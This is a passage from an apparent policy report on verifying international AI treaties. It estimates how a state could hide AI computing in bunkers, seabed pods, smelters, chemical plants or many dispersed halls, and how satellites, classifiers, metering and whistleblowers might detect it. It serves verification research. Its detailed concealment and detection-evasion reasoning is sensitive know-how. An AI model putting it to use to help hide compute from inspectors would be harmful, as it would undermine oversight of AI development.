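Since March 2026, a government that buries a data center can now plausibly explain the expense as protection from attack. That month, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that Amazon had still not restored its services in Bahrain and parts of the UAE by September.

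The UAE is reconsidering its plans for its largest AI project, a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi. Officials are considering building some of the data centers underground, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). They may also put those with the most sensitive data, such as military data, inside mountains. Reuters relied on unnamed sources and could not establish how close the plan was to being final. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was progressing as planned.

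Warner (2026) reports in *UAE infrastructure moves underground* that the UAE may put parts of Dubai's new airport project underground, as well as data centers, to protect them from attack.

This makes a new tunnel weaker evidence of cheating. Suppose a country has five large, unexplained tunnel projects, and other intelligence suggests that exactly one of them contains a hidden data center. Inspectors who visited them in random order would need three visits on average to find it. If fear of drones led the country to dig 15 more, inspectors would need about ten visits. Each challenge inspection would be more likely to find something innocent, even though the hidden site itself would be no better concealed.

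Fear of attack could also give a state an innocent reason to keep locations secret. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video with a map of Stargate UAE, the first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus, and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Two people confirmed the location to Reuters, which reported that it had not been publicly known. A government could argue that a list of its data centers would help an enemy choose targets. It would have less reason to object to a confidential declaration to inspectors, as long as it trusted them not to leak it.

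The episode is also slight evidence against relying on secrecy for protection, but it is only weak evidence about hidden facilities, because a 1 GW construction site is enormous and Iran may have learned the location from people rather than images.

Unused underground space beside a declared data center would make inspection especially difficult. At a site like the Lefdal mine, where five of six levels are unused, inspectors could check the declared hall and miss computers on another level. They would also have to inspect the unused levels, or check that the power and cooling of the whole mine matched the declared equipment.

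Cost would not deter a determined state. Larry Hall, who sells bunkers in the United States, says in *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026) that a nuclear-hardened underground building costs more than $2,000 per square foot, about twice as much as one above ground. For a data center of 20,000 square meters, the extra cost would be a little over $200 million. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* puts the cost of an AI data center, including the servers, at $50 billion or more per gigawatt, or at least $5 billion for 100 MW. Going underground would therefore add about 4 percent to the cost of a 100 MW data center of that size, although Hall's price leaves out the more complicated cooling and power supply.

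The delay could matter more. Hall expects an underground site to take more than three years to build, compared with one and a half to three years above ground. Satellites would have more time to photograph the construction, and the chips would be older when the site opened unless the state bought them late in the build.

Jones found in March that few data center companies were building underground. Saudi Arabia's AI company Humain has joined G42 in promising to harden its sites, according to EnterpriseAM, but neither has given details. If hardened data centers remain rare, an undeclared one will still stand out.

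### The seabed as an alternative

A state could also try to hide its chips under water. Teague and colleagues studied whether 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed could train a leading model. They assume 75 to 100 sealed pods of 2 MW each, spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares. No independently verified underwater pod has reached that power. Microsoft's best-known pod had 864 servers and drew 240 kW while it sat on the seabed off Orkney from 2018 to 2020.

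Power and cooling would be manageable for an undersea data center, because submarine cables already carry around a gigawatt and the sea would absorb the heat. Maintenance is the main obstacle. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected failures interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. If failures increased in proportion to the number of chips, 100,000 H100s would have one about every 30 minutes.

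On land, a technician can often fix such a failure by cleaning an optical fiber or reseating a connector, but operators can't open a sealed pod without raising it. Fewer than 1 percent of the servers in Microsoft's pod failed, about an eighth of the rate on land, but the pod lacked the dense network of optical links that large training runs need. Teague and colleagues think a state could install enough spare links and chips to work around the failures, but that this would take a lot of money and time.

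They doubt that thermal satellites would find a working site in open coastal water. Even if a compact cluster released 200 MW of heat into a shallow summer surface layer, a current of 0.17 meters per second would limit the warming to about 0.3 °C, which is within natural variation. Coastal currents are usually faster.

Sound carries farther, and an underwater microphone might pick up the steady 100 or 120 hertz tone of the pods' transformers from 5 to 20 kilometers away. The microphone would usually have to be inside the suspect country's territorial waters, which extend 22 kilometers from the coast. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations make similar tones, so someone would probably have to inspect the seabed with sonar to confirm what was there.

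Ships offer the best chance of detection. Only about 60 vessels worldwide lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the heavy power cables that such a site would need. Most ships broadcast their position, and radar satellites can help identify those that switch off their transmitters. Few shipyards can build the pressure-resistant hulls, and those that can are well known. If the state laid its cables before an agreement took effect, analysts would lose much of this evidence, but repair ships would probably keep returning to the same place.

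Teague and colleagues conclude that a cheating state would be more likely to choose an underground site or an ordinary industrial building than the seabed. They modeled only the seabed in detail, so the comparison rests on judgment. That judgment is well supported for underground sites, because technicians already work in mines like Lefdal and can replace a failed part by hand. Teague and colleagues consider an industrial building easier still, because trucks and workers attract no attention there and the state may not have to dig.

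## Could a data center be hidden in an existing factory or other building?

A working factory already has a roof, a power line, guards and truck traffic, and it may also have large cooling equipment. A state that put a data center inside one would mostly have to refit the interior. Optical satellites are most useful during construction, but they would miss most of this work because it would happen indoors.

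This argument rests on judgment more than on tests, and so does the ranking by Teague and colleagues, who consider this the easiest option.

Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, made a bolder version of the argument on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in October 2024. Asked how long China would need to build the world's largest AI data center, he doubted that outsiders would notice it, because China builds so many factories and power plants that another gigawatt would hardly stand out. He said China could also stop making aluminum at an existing plant and run AI chips there while other smelters made up the lost metal.

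Speaking informally and apparently from memory, he put the largest Chinese smelter at more than 5 GW. Filling a plant that size with computers would take about 3.5 million H100s, or roughly a quarter of all the AI computing delivered worldwide by late 2025. His idea is more plausible for a hall of 100 MW. He also did not discuss how an intelligence agency would search, and analysts might still recognize a building that uses a gigawatt, even if that is small compared with China's grid.

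Companies' choice of sites supports one part of the argument, that an existing power connection is valuable. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, power determines where companies build. The Information reports that Microsoft found a huge unused substation in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin. A utility had built it for a display factory that the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn then abandoned. Microsoft's data center there now runs more than 350 MW of AI computing. But Microsoft put up new buildings, so it saved time on the power supply and not on construction.

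### A 100 MW hall inside an aluminum smelter

A smelter makes aluminum by passing electricity through alumina, a white powder refined from ore, in hundreds of large cells called pots. A plant that produces 500,000 tonnes a year at 14 megawatt-hours per tonne draws a steady load of about 800 MW. A 100 MW data hall would need one eighth of that.

But the smelter already uses this electricity. To run the hall as well, the site must either draw 900 MW, if its lines and transformers can carry that much, or make less aluminum. Diverting 100 MW to the hall would cut output by about 63,000 tonnes a year, to 437,000.

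The state then has to account for the difference. If the plant reports its true output and power use, it appears to need 16 megawatt-hours per tonne, which is high for a modern smelter but believable for an old one. If it keeps reporting 500,000 tonnes, it has to claim 63,000 tonnes of metal that it didn't make. Neither discrepancy would stand out in national statistics, because China makes more than 40 million tonnes of aluminum a year and the missing metal would be less than 0.2 percent of that.

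Deliveries and shipments would fall only a little. Each tonne of aluminum takes about 1.9 tonnes of alumina, so at full output some 2,600 tonnes of alumina arrive and 1,400 tonnes of metal leave each day. If everything went by road in 25-tonne loads, that would be 160 truckloads a day, or 140 with the hall running. An analyst with occasional images could easily miss the drop, especially if the plant receives alumina by train or ship and keeps large stocks.

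Delivering the computers would barely add to the smelter's traffic. A 100 MW hall holds about 70,000 H100s in 8,750 servers, which together weigh around 1,100 tonnes. Even at 10 tonnes per truck, that is about 110 trips, fewer than the smelter normally generates in a day. Racks, cables and transformers would add more, but crews could spread those deliveries over months.

Heat is a better clue. An 800 MW smelter stores roughly 45 percent of its electricity in the metal and releases the other 440 MW as heat. Shutting one eighth of the pots removes 55 MW of that heat, but the data hall that uses the freed electricity adds 100 MW, so the site releases about 485 MW. Analysts would struggle to measure a 10 percent increase, but they might notice that some of the heat had moved.

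A smelter's pots stand in long rows, and the air they heat rises through vents along the roof. In a sharp thermal image taken at night, a row of idle pots would show up as a cool stretch of a warm roof. The data hall's heat would come out somewhere else, through fans, cooling towers or water pipes. A smelter has an excellent power supply for a data center, but it has little equipment that could remove 100 MW of heat from computers, because air cools the pots directly.

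Smelters also shut down pots for repairs, or when metal prices fall or electricity runs short. An analyst would therefore look for idle pots together with new warm equipment and power use that hasn't dropped, all lasting for months. Power use is the hardest of these to check because the state controls the utility's records. But if the smelter has its own coal-fired power station, coal deliveries and exhaust plumes give a rough idea of how much power the station is producing.

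The analyst would also have to know which smelter to study. It would take more than 80 plants the size of the example to match China's output, and a data center could also be hidden in other kinds of buildings.

### How xAI converted a factory in Memphis

The best public test of converting a factory into a data center is xAI's Colossus, which occupies a former Electrolux appliance plant. xAI never meant to hide the site; it publicized it and boasted about how fast the conversion was.

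xAI says it had the first 100,000 chips running in 122 days and doubled the number in another 92. That count may leave out some of the preparation, but using an existing building clearly saved a lot of time compared with the usual 18 to 30 months.

However, the substation next to the factory could provide only 8 MW, about 6 percent of what 100,000 H100s need. By May 2025, according to FAS, the local utility was supplying another 142 MW through a newly built substation and was building capacity for a further 150 MW. xAI also brought in the gas turbines that later exceeded its permit, and rows of cooling towers and air-cooled chillers.

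As at other data centers, the equipment outside reveals the data center. An analyst comparing images from before and after the conversion would have seen an idle factory gain, within months, the outdoor equipment of an industrial site that uses a lot of power.

Colossus therefore shows that a conversion can be fast, but not whether one can be discreet. xAI needed so much new equipment because an appliance factory uses far less power than a data center and needs far less cooling. A state could choose a plant whose power supply and cooling were closer to what a data center needs, but there is no public record of anyone testing how much new equipment would then be visible outside.

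### What the FAS study tested

The details about Colossus come from a study that tested what optical images can establish about known data centers. Its author, a trained imagery analyst, had also worked on Epoch AI's map. The study covered only large sites, with a capacity of at least 50 to 100 MW. The author examined two of them closely, Khazna's Ajman site to track construction and Colossus to identify equipment.

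Satellite images of the Ajman site supported one of Khazna's claims and contradicted others. The company announced on October 15, 2024, that it had broken ground, and a free Sentinel-2 image from the previous day shows disturbed earth and the outline of the site. Khazna promised to have the data center operating by the third quarter of 2025. By April 2025, it had changed its forecast and expected to finish only the first phase, in December 2026. Based on the images, FAS found this date much more realistic.

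Converting an existing building avoids the long period of visible construction seen at Ajman. Satellites recorded the first construction yards there in May 2024 and were still recording progress on the roof 18 months later. At Colossus, the building already existed, so the images could reveal only changes around it.

At Colossus, the utility published an annotated satellite image that gave the capacity of the first new substation as 150 MW. Another substation looked about as large, so the author inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW, which agreed with the utility's later announcement. An image from October 2025 showed 12 gas turbines, when xAI was allowed to keep up to 15.

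The estimate based on cooling equipment was much less precise. Epoch AI's method put the site's power at 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published figure of 300 MW.

These results are weak evidence of how well analysts could identify a hidden site. The author knew from the start that both places were data centers, and used permits, press releases and utility documents to interpret the images. The study did not test whether an analyst could pick either site out of a set of unlabeled factories. FAS warns that smaller data centers in existing buildings may lack the features it describes, and considers automated detection mostly conceptual so far.

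### Which buildings would match a data center

A good host needs a large electricity supply, a steady load, and a reason to release a lot of low-temperature heat. The table compares seven types of site by these criteria, and its last column lists the mismatch that analysts or inspectors would be most likely to find.

| Host | Normal electricity load | Existing cooling | Likely mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
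| Aluminum smelter | Steady, often hundreds of MW | Mostly roof vents | Idle pots and new coolers |
| Steelworks with electric furnaces | Surges with each batch | Cooling towers | High load when the furnaces are off |
| Chemical plant | Steady, tens to hundreds of MW | Often many cooling towers | Too little product for the power used |
| Chip factory | Steady, sometimes 100 MW or more | Chillers and cooling towers | Little outside, but inspectors may already visit |
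| Power station | Generates its own | Very large | Too little power sent out for the fuel burned |
| Military base | Usually much smaller | Usually little | New power lines and coolers |
| Declared data center | Steady | Same as for a hidden hall | More power and cooling than the declared chips need |

Grid records would reveal a data center hidden in a steelworks, even though steelworks seem suitable because of their size. IFP, a Washington think tank, compares 100 MW to the power needed to melt 150 tons of steel in an electric furnace. Such a furnace works in batches, so its load rises and falls, while a data center's load stays nearly flat. The difference would be clearest during maintenance, when the furnaces stop and the plant's power use should fall close to zero.

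A chemical plant is a better match for a data center than a smelter is. Many chemical plants run day and night and have cooling towers for their own processes. They also make many products from many ingredients, so outsiders would find it hard to calculate how much electricity a particular plant should use. That calculation is much easier for a smelter, because it makes one metal from one main ingredient.

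Power stations are an even better physical match. A coal-fired station that generates 1,000 MW at 40 percent efficiency burns 2,500 MW of fuel, and its cooling system removes about 1,200 MW of heat. A 100 MW data hall would add only 8 percent to that heat, and its electricity would not pass through the public grid. The station would send out 10 percent less power than expected, but foreign analysts can rarely measure that from outside. A state would still need a large enough building on the site and an explanation for any new one.

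Chip factories resemble data centers most closely because they have similar cooling and receive valuable electronic equipment. But hiding a data center in one would be risky under an AI agreement, because under several of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, inspectors would visit chip factories to count new chips. A factory that makes older chips might get less attention.

Military bases offer secrecy rather than power or cooling. In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, the blogger bedwards repeats an argument by Joe Webster of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. Webster argues that a huge new military complex in southwest Beijing could hide a large AI data center because people expect such a complex to have guards and underground construction. There is no public evidence of AI computing there. The complex's size, roughly 1,500 acres,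 is also weak evidence, because a dense hall for 100,000 H100-equivalents would need only about 5 acres. The equipment to power and cool the hall would be harder to explain.

### Undeclared halls at declared data centers

A state could also declare a data center and conceal part of it. This is the hardest case to detect from above, because chillers, generators and a large substation are expected at any large data center. Scher and Thiergart add that satellite images probably can't distinguish AI data centers from other data centers. If the agreement did not cover ordinary cloud computing centers, a state could therefore present the whole site as one.

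Measuring the cooling equipment may not reveal an undeclared hall. At Colossus, Epoch AI's method gave a range 300 MW wide, and an undeclared 100 MW hall beside 300 MW of declared computing would fall well within that uncertainty. Counting equipment during construction would narrow the range, but the owner could say that the extra coolers were spares or meant for future growth.

Regular visits are no protection if the host decides which doors to open, as Iraq's calutron work at Tuwaitha showed.

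*Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats undeclared computing at known data centers as a separate problem from finding unknown ones. To rule out hidden rooms, it suggests checks modeled on the IAEA's design verification, in which inspectors compare a plant with its drawings. Inspectors could also meter all the power entering the site. If the declared chips and cooling used 300 MW and the meters showed 400 MW, the owner would have to explain the other 100 MW. Inspectors would also need to trace the cables, because a hidden hall might have its own supply.

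A declared site is thus an excellent place to hide a data center from satellites, but not from inspectors who can go anywhere on it. The strict draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require monitoring at declared sites, so a cheating state might prefer a chemical plant that no inspector has reason to visit.

### When only a visit can settle the question

An image is useful evidence only if a data hall would change how the site looks. The factory in Memphis did look different, so analysts could date the new equipment, estimate its capacity and ask whether the owner's story explained it. A power station or large chemical plant with spare cooling might look almost the same with or without a data hall, and sharper or more frequent images would then add very little.

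Other sensors could detect some of what satellites miss. Koopmanschap and Barten note that aircraft can photograph a building from the side and show details a few centimeters across. These images might reveal new vents in a wall, but they show only the exterior, and a state can close its airspace. Sensors on the ground might pick up vibrations from fans and compressors, but they have to be close to the building, and ordinary factories also have many fans and compressors.

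Inspectors can't visit every plausible factory in a large country, so they need evidence to decide where to look. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists two possible sources. When an agreement begins, its parties would locate most existing chips, and a large shortfall would show that some were missing, though not where they were. Whistleblowers could also tell inspectors which building to search.

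A data center in a working factory would be hard to keep secret from the factory's staff. Hundreds of employees who hadn't been told about it might wonder about a closed hall, new cables and falling production. A state could keep them away from the hall or replace them, but replacing them would increase the number of people who know about the data center. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, the value of whistleblower programs is likely to depend on the number of accomplices and their loyalty.

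Once inside, inspectors would need to enter every space large enough for the suspected data hall and find out where the electricity went. They would not have to learn how the factory made its products, so the owner could cover sensitive machinery as long as it did not fill a whole building.

The owner might try to empty the hall before inspectors arrive. At 10 tonnes per truck, about 110 trucks could carry away the servers of a 100 MW site, roughly as many as inspectors saw leaving the camp near Fallujah in 1991. The draft treaty allows five days just to clarify a suspicion, which might be enough time to remove many of the servers, but removing the transformers, heavy cables and cooling pipes would take much longer. Satellites could monitor the gates for unusual traffic during this time, although 110 trucks might not stand out at a busy plant.

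## Does splitting the computing across many small halls make it harder to find?

A state that can't hide one 100 MW data center could divide its chips among ten halls of 10 MW, or a hundred of 1 MW. Each hall would look more ordinary, but inspectors would have more halls to find. Splitting the chips is worthwhile only if chips in separate places can still do the work the state wants.

### What a smaller hall looks like

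Koopmanschap and Barten compare cooling equipment at three facility sizes. At 10,000 H100-equivalents, or about 10 MW, they expect arrays of cooling towers or large water-cooled chiller plants. These are only economical above 5 to 10 MW and would look odd on such a small building.

Air-cooled chillers are enough for a hall with 1,000 H100-equivalents. Standard designs for a 1 MW data center from the equipment makers Vertiv and Schneider Electric have no cooling towers. One or two large chillers can remove a megawatt of heat, and hospitals, hotels and supermarkets use the same machines. About 3 percent of the roughly 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States have central chillers, so a search for chillers would turn up almost 180,000 candidates.

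A facility with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-meter shipping container, and its outdoor units look like ordinary air conditioning. About 43 percent of American commercial buildings, or roughly 2.5 million, have packaged air conditioners of this kind.

Electricity use also becomes less informative as halls get smaller, because more sites draw similar amounts of power. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Cold stores, telephone exchanges and large hospitals also draw steady loads at the lower end of this range.

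These sizes assume actual H100s. With the more efficient chips expected by 2028, a hall for 10,000 H100-equivalents would fall near the bottom of the range where cooling towers make economic sense.

### The classifier behind the 10 MW threshold

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect undisguised facilities above 10 MW but might miss smaller ones. Their evidence is a single experiment by Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher who published an image classifier on GitHub in 2025. The program sorts images into data centers and other buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognized every data center above 10 MW in Clymer's sample and missed all four below that, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

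Four misses are very little evidence. A classifier that found half of all small data centers would still miss four in a row about 6 percent of the time. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so performance could start to drop anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold rests on one analysis and do not report how many larger sites Clymer tested.

They also don't give a false alarm rate, which matters at least as much when searching a whole country. If a classifier wrongly flagged one in a thousand buildings and analysts ran it on a million, they would have a thousand false alarms to check.

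An older project shows how much worse a classifier can perform in a real search than in testing. *OGNet* (2020) describes a classifier for oil refineries, which are much more distinctive than data centers. In testing, it found every refinery, and three quarters of the sites it flagged were refineries. The researchers then ran it across the United States, where it flagged 1,902 sites even after they had excluded two regions with many false alarms. Only 114 were refineries. Another 336 were petroleum terminals, which store fuel, and the other 1,452 were neither.

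The classifier also found only 108 of the 147 refineries in existing databases, or 73 percent, compared with 100 percent in the test. Image recognition has improved since 2020, but a search for data centers would also have to contend with owners who are trying to hide them.

### When more halls mean more risk

Suppose inspectors find each of N halls with probability p, and finding one doesn't change the chance of finding another. They miss every hall with probability (1 − p)^N, so they find at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N.

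With ten halls and a 20 percent chance of finding each, the chance of finding at least one is 89 percent. With a hundred halls and a 2 percent chance of finding each, it is 87 percent, so the state gains almost nothing by making each hall ten times harder to find.

Dispersion helps only if the chance of finding each hall falls faster than the number of halls grows. If each of a hundred halls had a 1 percent chance of discovery, inspectors would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one. At 0.1 percent per hall, that drops to about 10 percent.

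The table shows different ways to divide 100,000 H100-equivalents among halls. The last column gives the chance of discovery per hall that would leave the state with a 50% chance of keeping every hall secret.

| Number of halls | H100-equivalents in each | Power of each | Chance of discovery per hall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 130–150 MW | 50% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 10–15 MW | 6.7% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1–1.5 MW | 0.69% |
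| 1,000 | 100 | 100–150 kW | 0.07% |
| 6,250 | 16 | 16–24 kW | 0.01% |

For satellites, p could plausibly fall this fast between 10,000 and 1,000 H100-equivalents, because the cooling equipment stops being unusual. If analysts can't tell a hidden hall from 180,000 other buildings with chillers, they can only pick buildings at random. Inspecting 100 of them would give about a 5 percent chance of finding at least one of 100 hidden halls.

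Splitting the computing across more halls increases the risk that someone will reveal one, because even a small hall needs a power connection, deliveries and someone to repair it. If each hall had a 1 percent chance of being betrayed, whatever its size, ten halls would give a 10 percent chance of at least one leak, a hundred would give 63 percent, and a thousand would make a leak practically certain. Dispersion therefore protects a state mainly from satellites, while increasing its exposure to human sources.

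### Does one find expose the rest?

The formula assumes that the chance of finding each hall is independent of the others, which would not be true if one organization built them all. Suppose ten halls share a disguise, and analysts have a 20 percent chance of seeing through it. They will then find either all ten or none, so the chance of finding at least one is 20 percent, rather than the 89 percent the formula gives. A shared design makes a first discovery less likely but much more damaging, as China's missile silo domes showed.

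Shared suppliers, bank accounts, technicians and network connections can also link the halls. An inspector who finds one hall can ask who installed its transformer and where else that person worked. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an evader could obscure the network links with virtual private networks and misleading traffic, but a visit to one site might still expose the whole operation.

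How much a single find matters also depends on the state's goal. Finding one hall is enough to ruin a plan to cheat in secret, but dispersion is more attractive if the state mainly wants to keep its computing. On average, inspectors find a fraction p of the halls, so the state would lose 20 percent of its computing in the ten-hall example and only 2 percent in the hundred-hall example, if one find did not lead to others.

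A government can also more easily deny responsibility for a small hall. It could claim that a university or private company forgot to register a room with a few dozen chips, but it could not plausibly say that about 100,000 chips.

### Can scattered halls train a model together?

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, over many thousands of steps. When several sites train one model, each normally holds a full copy and works on different data. The sites have to combine their adjustments after each step to keep the copies identical.

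One set of adjustments to a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. If a training step takes ten seconds, each site has to send 112 gigabits per second. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues treats separate chips as one cluster if the connections between them exceed 25 gigabits per second. MIRI explains that the drafters chose this speed because it is slower than the links inside AI data centers but faster than almost any internet connection outside them.

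Researchers have found ways for sites to exchange much less data. With DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind published in 2023, each site trains alone for perhaps 500 steps before the sites combine their results. In the example above, the sites would exchange 140 gigabytes every 83 minutes, an average of 0.22 gigabits per second. Compressing each adjustment to four bits reduces this to 56 megabits per second, which many home internet connections can handle.

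Clark (2025), in *Import AI 398*, describes a later DeepMind method that made distributed training about 100 times more bandwidth-efficient. Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, points out that much AI policy assumes governments can control development by monitoring large data centers, and that distributed training breaks this assumption.

Splitting training across sites still has drawbacks. When sites train alone for a while, their versions of the model diverge, and averaging the results loses some of the progress. Each added site brings a smaller gain. Every site also needs enough memory for the model, unless the operators split the model itself between sites, which requires more frequent communication. Fast sites may have to wait for slow ones.

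Several groups have openly trained models on computers spread across many sites. In late 2024 the American company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on about 1 trillion tokens (pieces of text), using up to 112 H100s on three continents. In March 2026 Covenant AI reported training a model with 72 billion parameters over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens. By a standard rule of thumb, training takes six FLOP per parameter per token, which gives about 6 × 10^22 FLOP for the first model and 4.8 × 10^23 for the second.

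Covenant AI's run was therefore about half the size at which the draft treaty would ban training outright, and well within the range it would supervise. It was roughly a thousandth the size of the largest training runs of 2025. Training on scattered chips has come close to exceeding a strict limit, but nobody has shown that it can produce a leading model over ordinary internet connections.

Large companies train across sites at a much greater scale. Google's June 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 describes training on several groups of 8,960 chips in multiple data centers. But Google has its own fiber network, and a site housing even one of those groups would be conspicuous. This is better evidence that a hidden project could be split among a few large halls than among hundreds of small ones.

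Distributed training also creates traffic between sites that could expose them. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that intercepting communications would reveal little about a normal training cluster, because the distinctive traffic stays on its internal network and the operator can disconnect the cluster from the internet. Scattered halls, however, have to exchange data with one another during training. Their operators could encrypt the traffic or use a state-owned network, but someone monitoring the lines might still notice regular bursts of data between supposedly unrelated buildings.

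### Running models and generating data

Halls that only run a finished model hardly need to communicate with each other. Each receives a copy once and then handles requests on its own. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up about 1,000 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of 16 H100s. Even a hall that produced a million tokens per second would send out only about 32 megabits per second of plain text.

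A state could use such halls to run AI agents or to write training data for another model. The halls can also do part of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. Generating the attempts takes much of the computing, and separate sites can do it as long as they regularly receive an updated model. Prime Intellect demonstrated this in 2025 with INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, using chips run by contributors around the world.

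A cheater could therefore keep one moderately sized hall for the tightly connected part of the work and scatter the rest. The draft treaty partly addresses this by setting a stricter limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of an existing model. By the earlier estimate, 100 H100-equivalents would reach that limit in about 12 days.

### MIRI's analysis of illicit distributed training

Researchers at MIRI, where the draft treaty originated, found a weakness in the treaty's rule that owners must register any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. The rule already covers smaller groups of chips that work together over a network, but an evader could collect thousands of chips in unregistered groups and, if inspectors found one group, deny that it was connected to the others.

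To estimate how well this would work, a MIRI researcher built a simulator of training over the internet, based on published experiments. It extrapolates to scales that nobody has tried, so its results are less certain than those of the experiments.

To fix this, MIRI proposes limiting memory as well. Any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s, would have to be registered. Many less powerful chips have nearly as much memory as an H100, so they would reach this limit before the computing limit. Under the computing limit alone, an evader could put about 50 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, with 4,000 gigabytes of memory in total, in one unregistered node. The memory limit would allow only 16, with the computing power of about five H100s.

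MIRI estimates that this change would nearly double an evader's costs for a frontier-scale model and require five times as many nodes. The network would need tens of thousands of nodes. Technicians would visit each one to set it up and maintain it, and MIRI considers it impossible to guarantee that no technician would report the network.

At the failure rate Meta recorded while training Llama 3, 10,000 nodes with 16 chips each would have about 76 failures a day in total. Technicians could fix some remotely, but even if only a third needed a visit, they would make about 25 trips a day to unmarked rooms across the country.

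MIRI concludes that such an operation is highly unlikely to stay secret. That may be too confident for a state with a strong security service, since Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people for about 15 years before Pasechnik defected. But its staff worked at guarded institutes, so they were easier to isolate than technicians who drive from town to town.

The estimate also applies to frontier-scale models, and breaking the treaty's own limit takes much less hardware. 100 H100-equivalents could break it in about four months, so seven nodes just under the old registration threshold would be enough if they lost no efficiency. With A100s under the memory limit, it would take about 20 nodes. A dozen trusted technicians could maintain either network.

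The memory limit would at least complicate such a run. By a common rule for using computation efficiently, a run of 10^24 FLOP would train a model with about 90 billion parameters. Conventional training methods need roughly 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so this model would need more than 1,400 gigabytes, slightly too much for one unregistered node. The evader could still train a smaller model for longer, use a method that needs less memory, or split the model between nodes.

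Satellites would be almost useless against seven rooms that each draw about 20 kilowatts. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* groups large scattered collections of chips with hidden data centers in one verification task, and lists whistleblower programs, staff interviews and intelligence work as ways to find both. These methods don't depend on building size, but they are likely to find less when fewer people are involved.

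### Bitcoin mining in China after the 2021 ban

China's ban on cryptocurrency mining is the closest thing to a real test of dispersion. Nearly half of the world's bitcoin mining took place in China in early 2021. The authorities closed the large mines that summer and banned mining nationwide in September.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimates where mining takes place from the internet addresses of miners in certain mining pools, which combine miners' computing and divide the proceeds. It put China's share at 46 percent in April 2021, zero in July and August, 22 percent in September and 21 percent in January 2022. Miners could hardly have rebuilt so much in a month, so the researchers suspected that many had never stopped and had been disguising their locations. In November 2025 Reuters reported that China's share was about 14 percent, citing the industry tracker Hashrate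 Index.

Bitcoin mining used around 10 GW worldwide in early 2022, so China's share would have been about 2 GW, enough to power roughly 1.4 million H100s. The true figure could be much higher or lower, because the pools in the sample covered only part of the industry and miners can fake their location.

The Cambridge researchers named small, scattered operations and off-grid electricity among the main ways miners avoided the ban. A miner told CNBC in December 2021 that he had split his machines among several sites so that none stood out on the grid, and that he took some of his power directly from small dams.

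Chinese authorities searched for cryptocurrency miners mainly by checking network traffic and electricity use. In Jiangsu province, the telecommunications regulator found about 4,500 internet addresses used for mining, roughly a fifth of them at public institutions. Inner Mongolia had opened a hotline for tips before the national ban.

Heat can also expose a small mine. In the best-known example, police in Britain's West Midlands raided a building in May 2021 that they suspected was a cannabis farm, partly because a drone had detected a lot of heat. They found about 100 mining computers running on stolen electricity. The site probably used 100 to 300 kilowatts, so thermal imaging can find a site this small if someone has a reason to fly a drone over it.

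Some officials protected miners. In 2023, a Chinese court sentenced Xiao Yi, a former Communist Party chief of the city of Fuzhou in Jiangxi province, to life in prison for corruption and abuse of power. He had supported a mining company that used about a tenth of the city's electricity, and got officials to falsify statistics to hide it. Some of the mining that survived the ban may therefore have lasted because local officials tolerated it, not because it was well hidden.

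In some ways, a state hiding AI chips would have an easier task than the miners did. China's government searched its own territory, with its own police, utility records and control of the internet. Foreign inspectors would have none of these, and the host government could falsify records far more thoroughly than one city official could. AI operators also wouldn't need to contact public mining pools, whose traffic exposed many miners.

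But the miners' computers did not have to work together. A mine exchanges only tiny amounts of data with its pool, and when police close one mine, the others carry on. The miners were also thousands of separate businesses, so catching one rarely led police to the others. Their survival is therefore better evidence that scattered halls running finished models could survive than that a network training one could.

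## How large a hidden facility could escape detection?

How large a facility could stay hidden depends partly on how many innocent sites resemble it. A large industrial country has thousands of places where a data center could sit, and a cheating state would use only a few of them, so even a good test would flag mostly innocent sites.

### A search that flags mostly innocent sites

No published study has measured how well any test works on disguised data centers, so the numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a country has 20,000 industrial sites, 5 of which hide AI computing. Analysts run a test on images of all 20,000, and it catches 80 percent of the hidden facilities and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other sites. The test flags about 204 sites, of which 4 are hidden facilities, so each flagged site has about a 2 percent chance of being one. At 20 inspections a year, checking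 every flagged site would take about ten years.

The analysts then apply a second, independent test to the flagged sites. It also catches 80 percent of hidden facilities but wrongly flags 5 percent of innocent sites. About 3 hidden facilities and 10 innocent sites remain flagged. Inspectors could visit all 13 within a year, but about two of the five hidden facilities have now been missed, compared with one after the first test. A state with only one hidden facility would have a 36 percent chance of escaping inspection.

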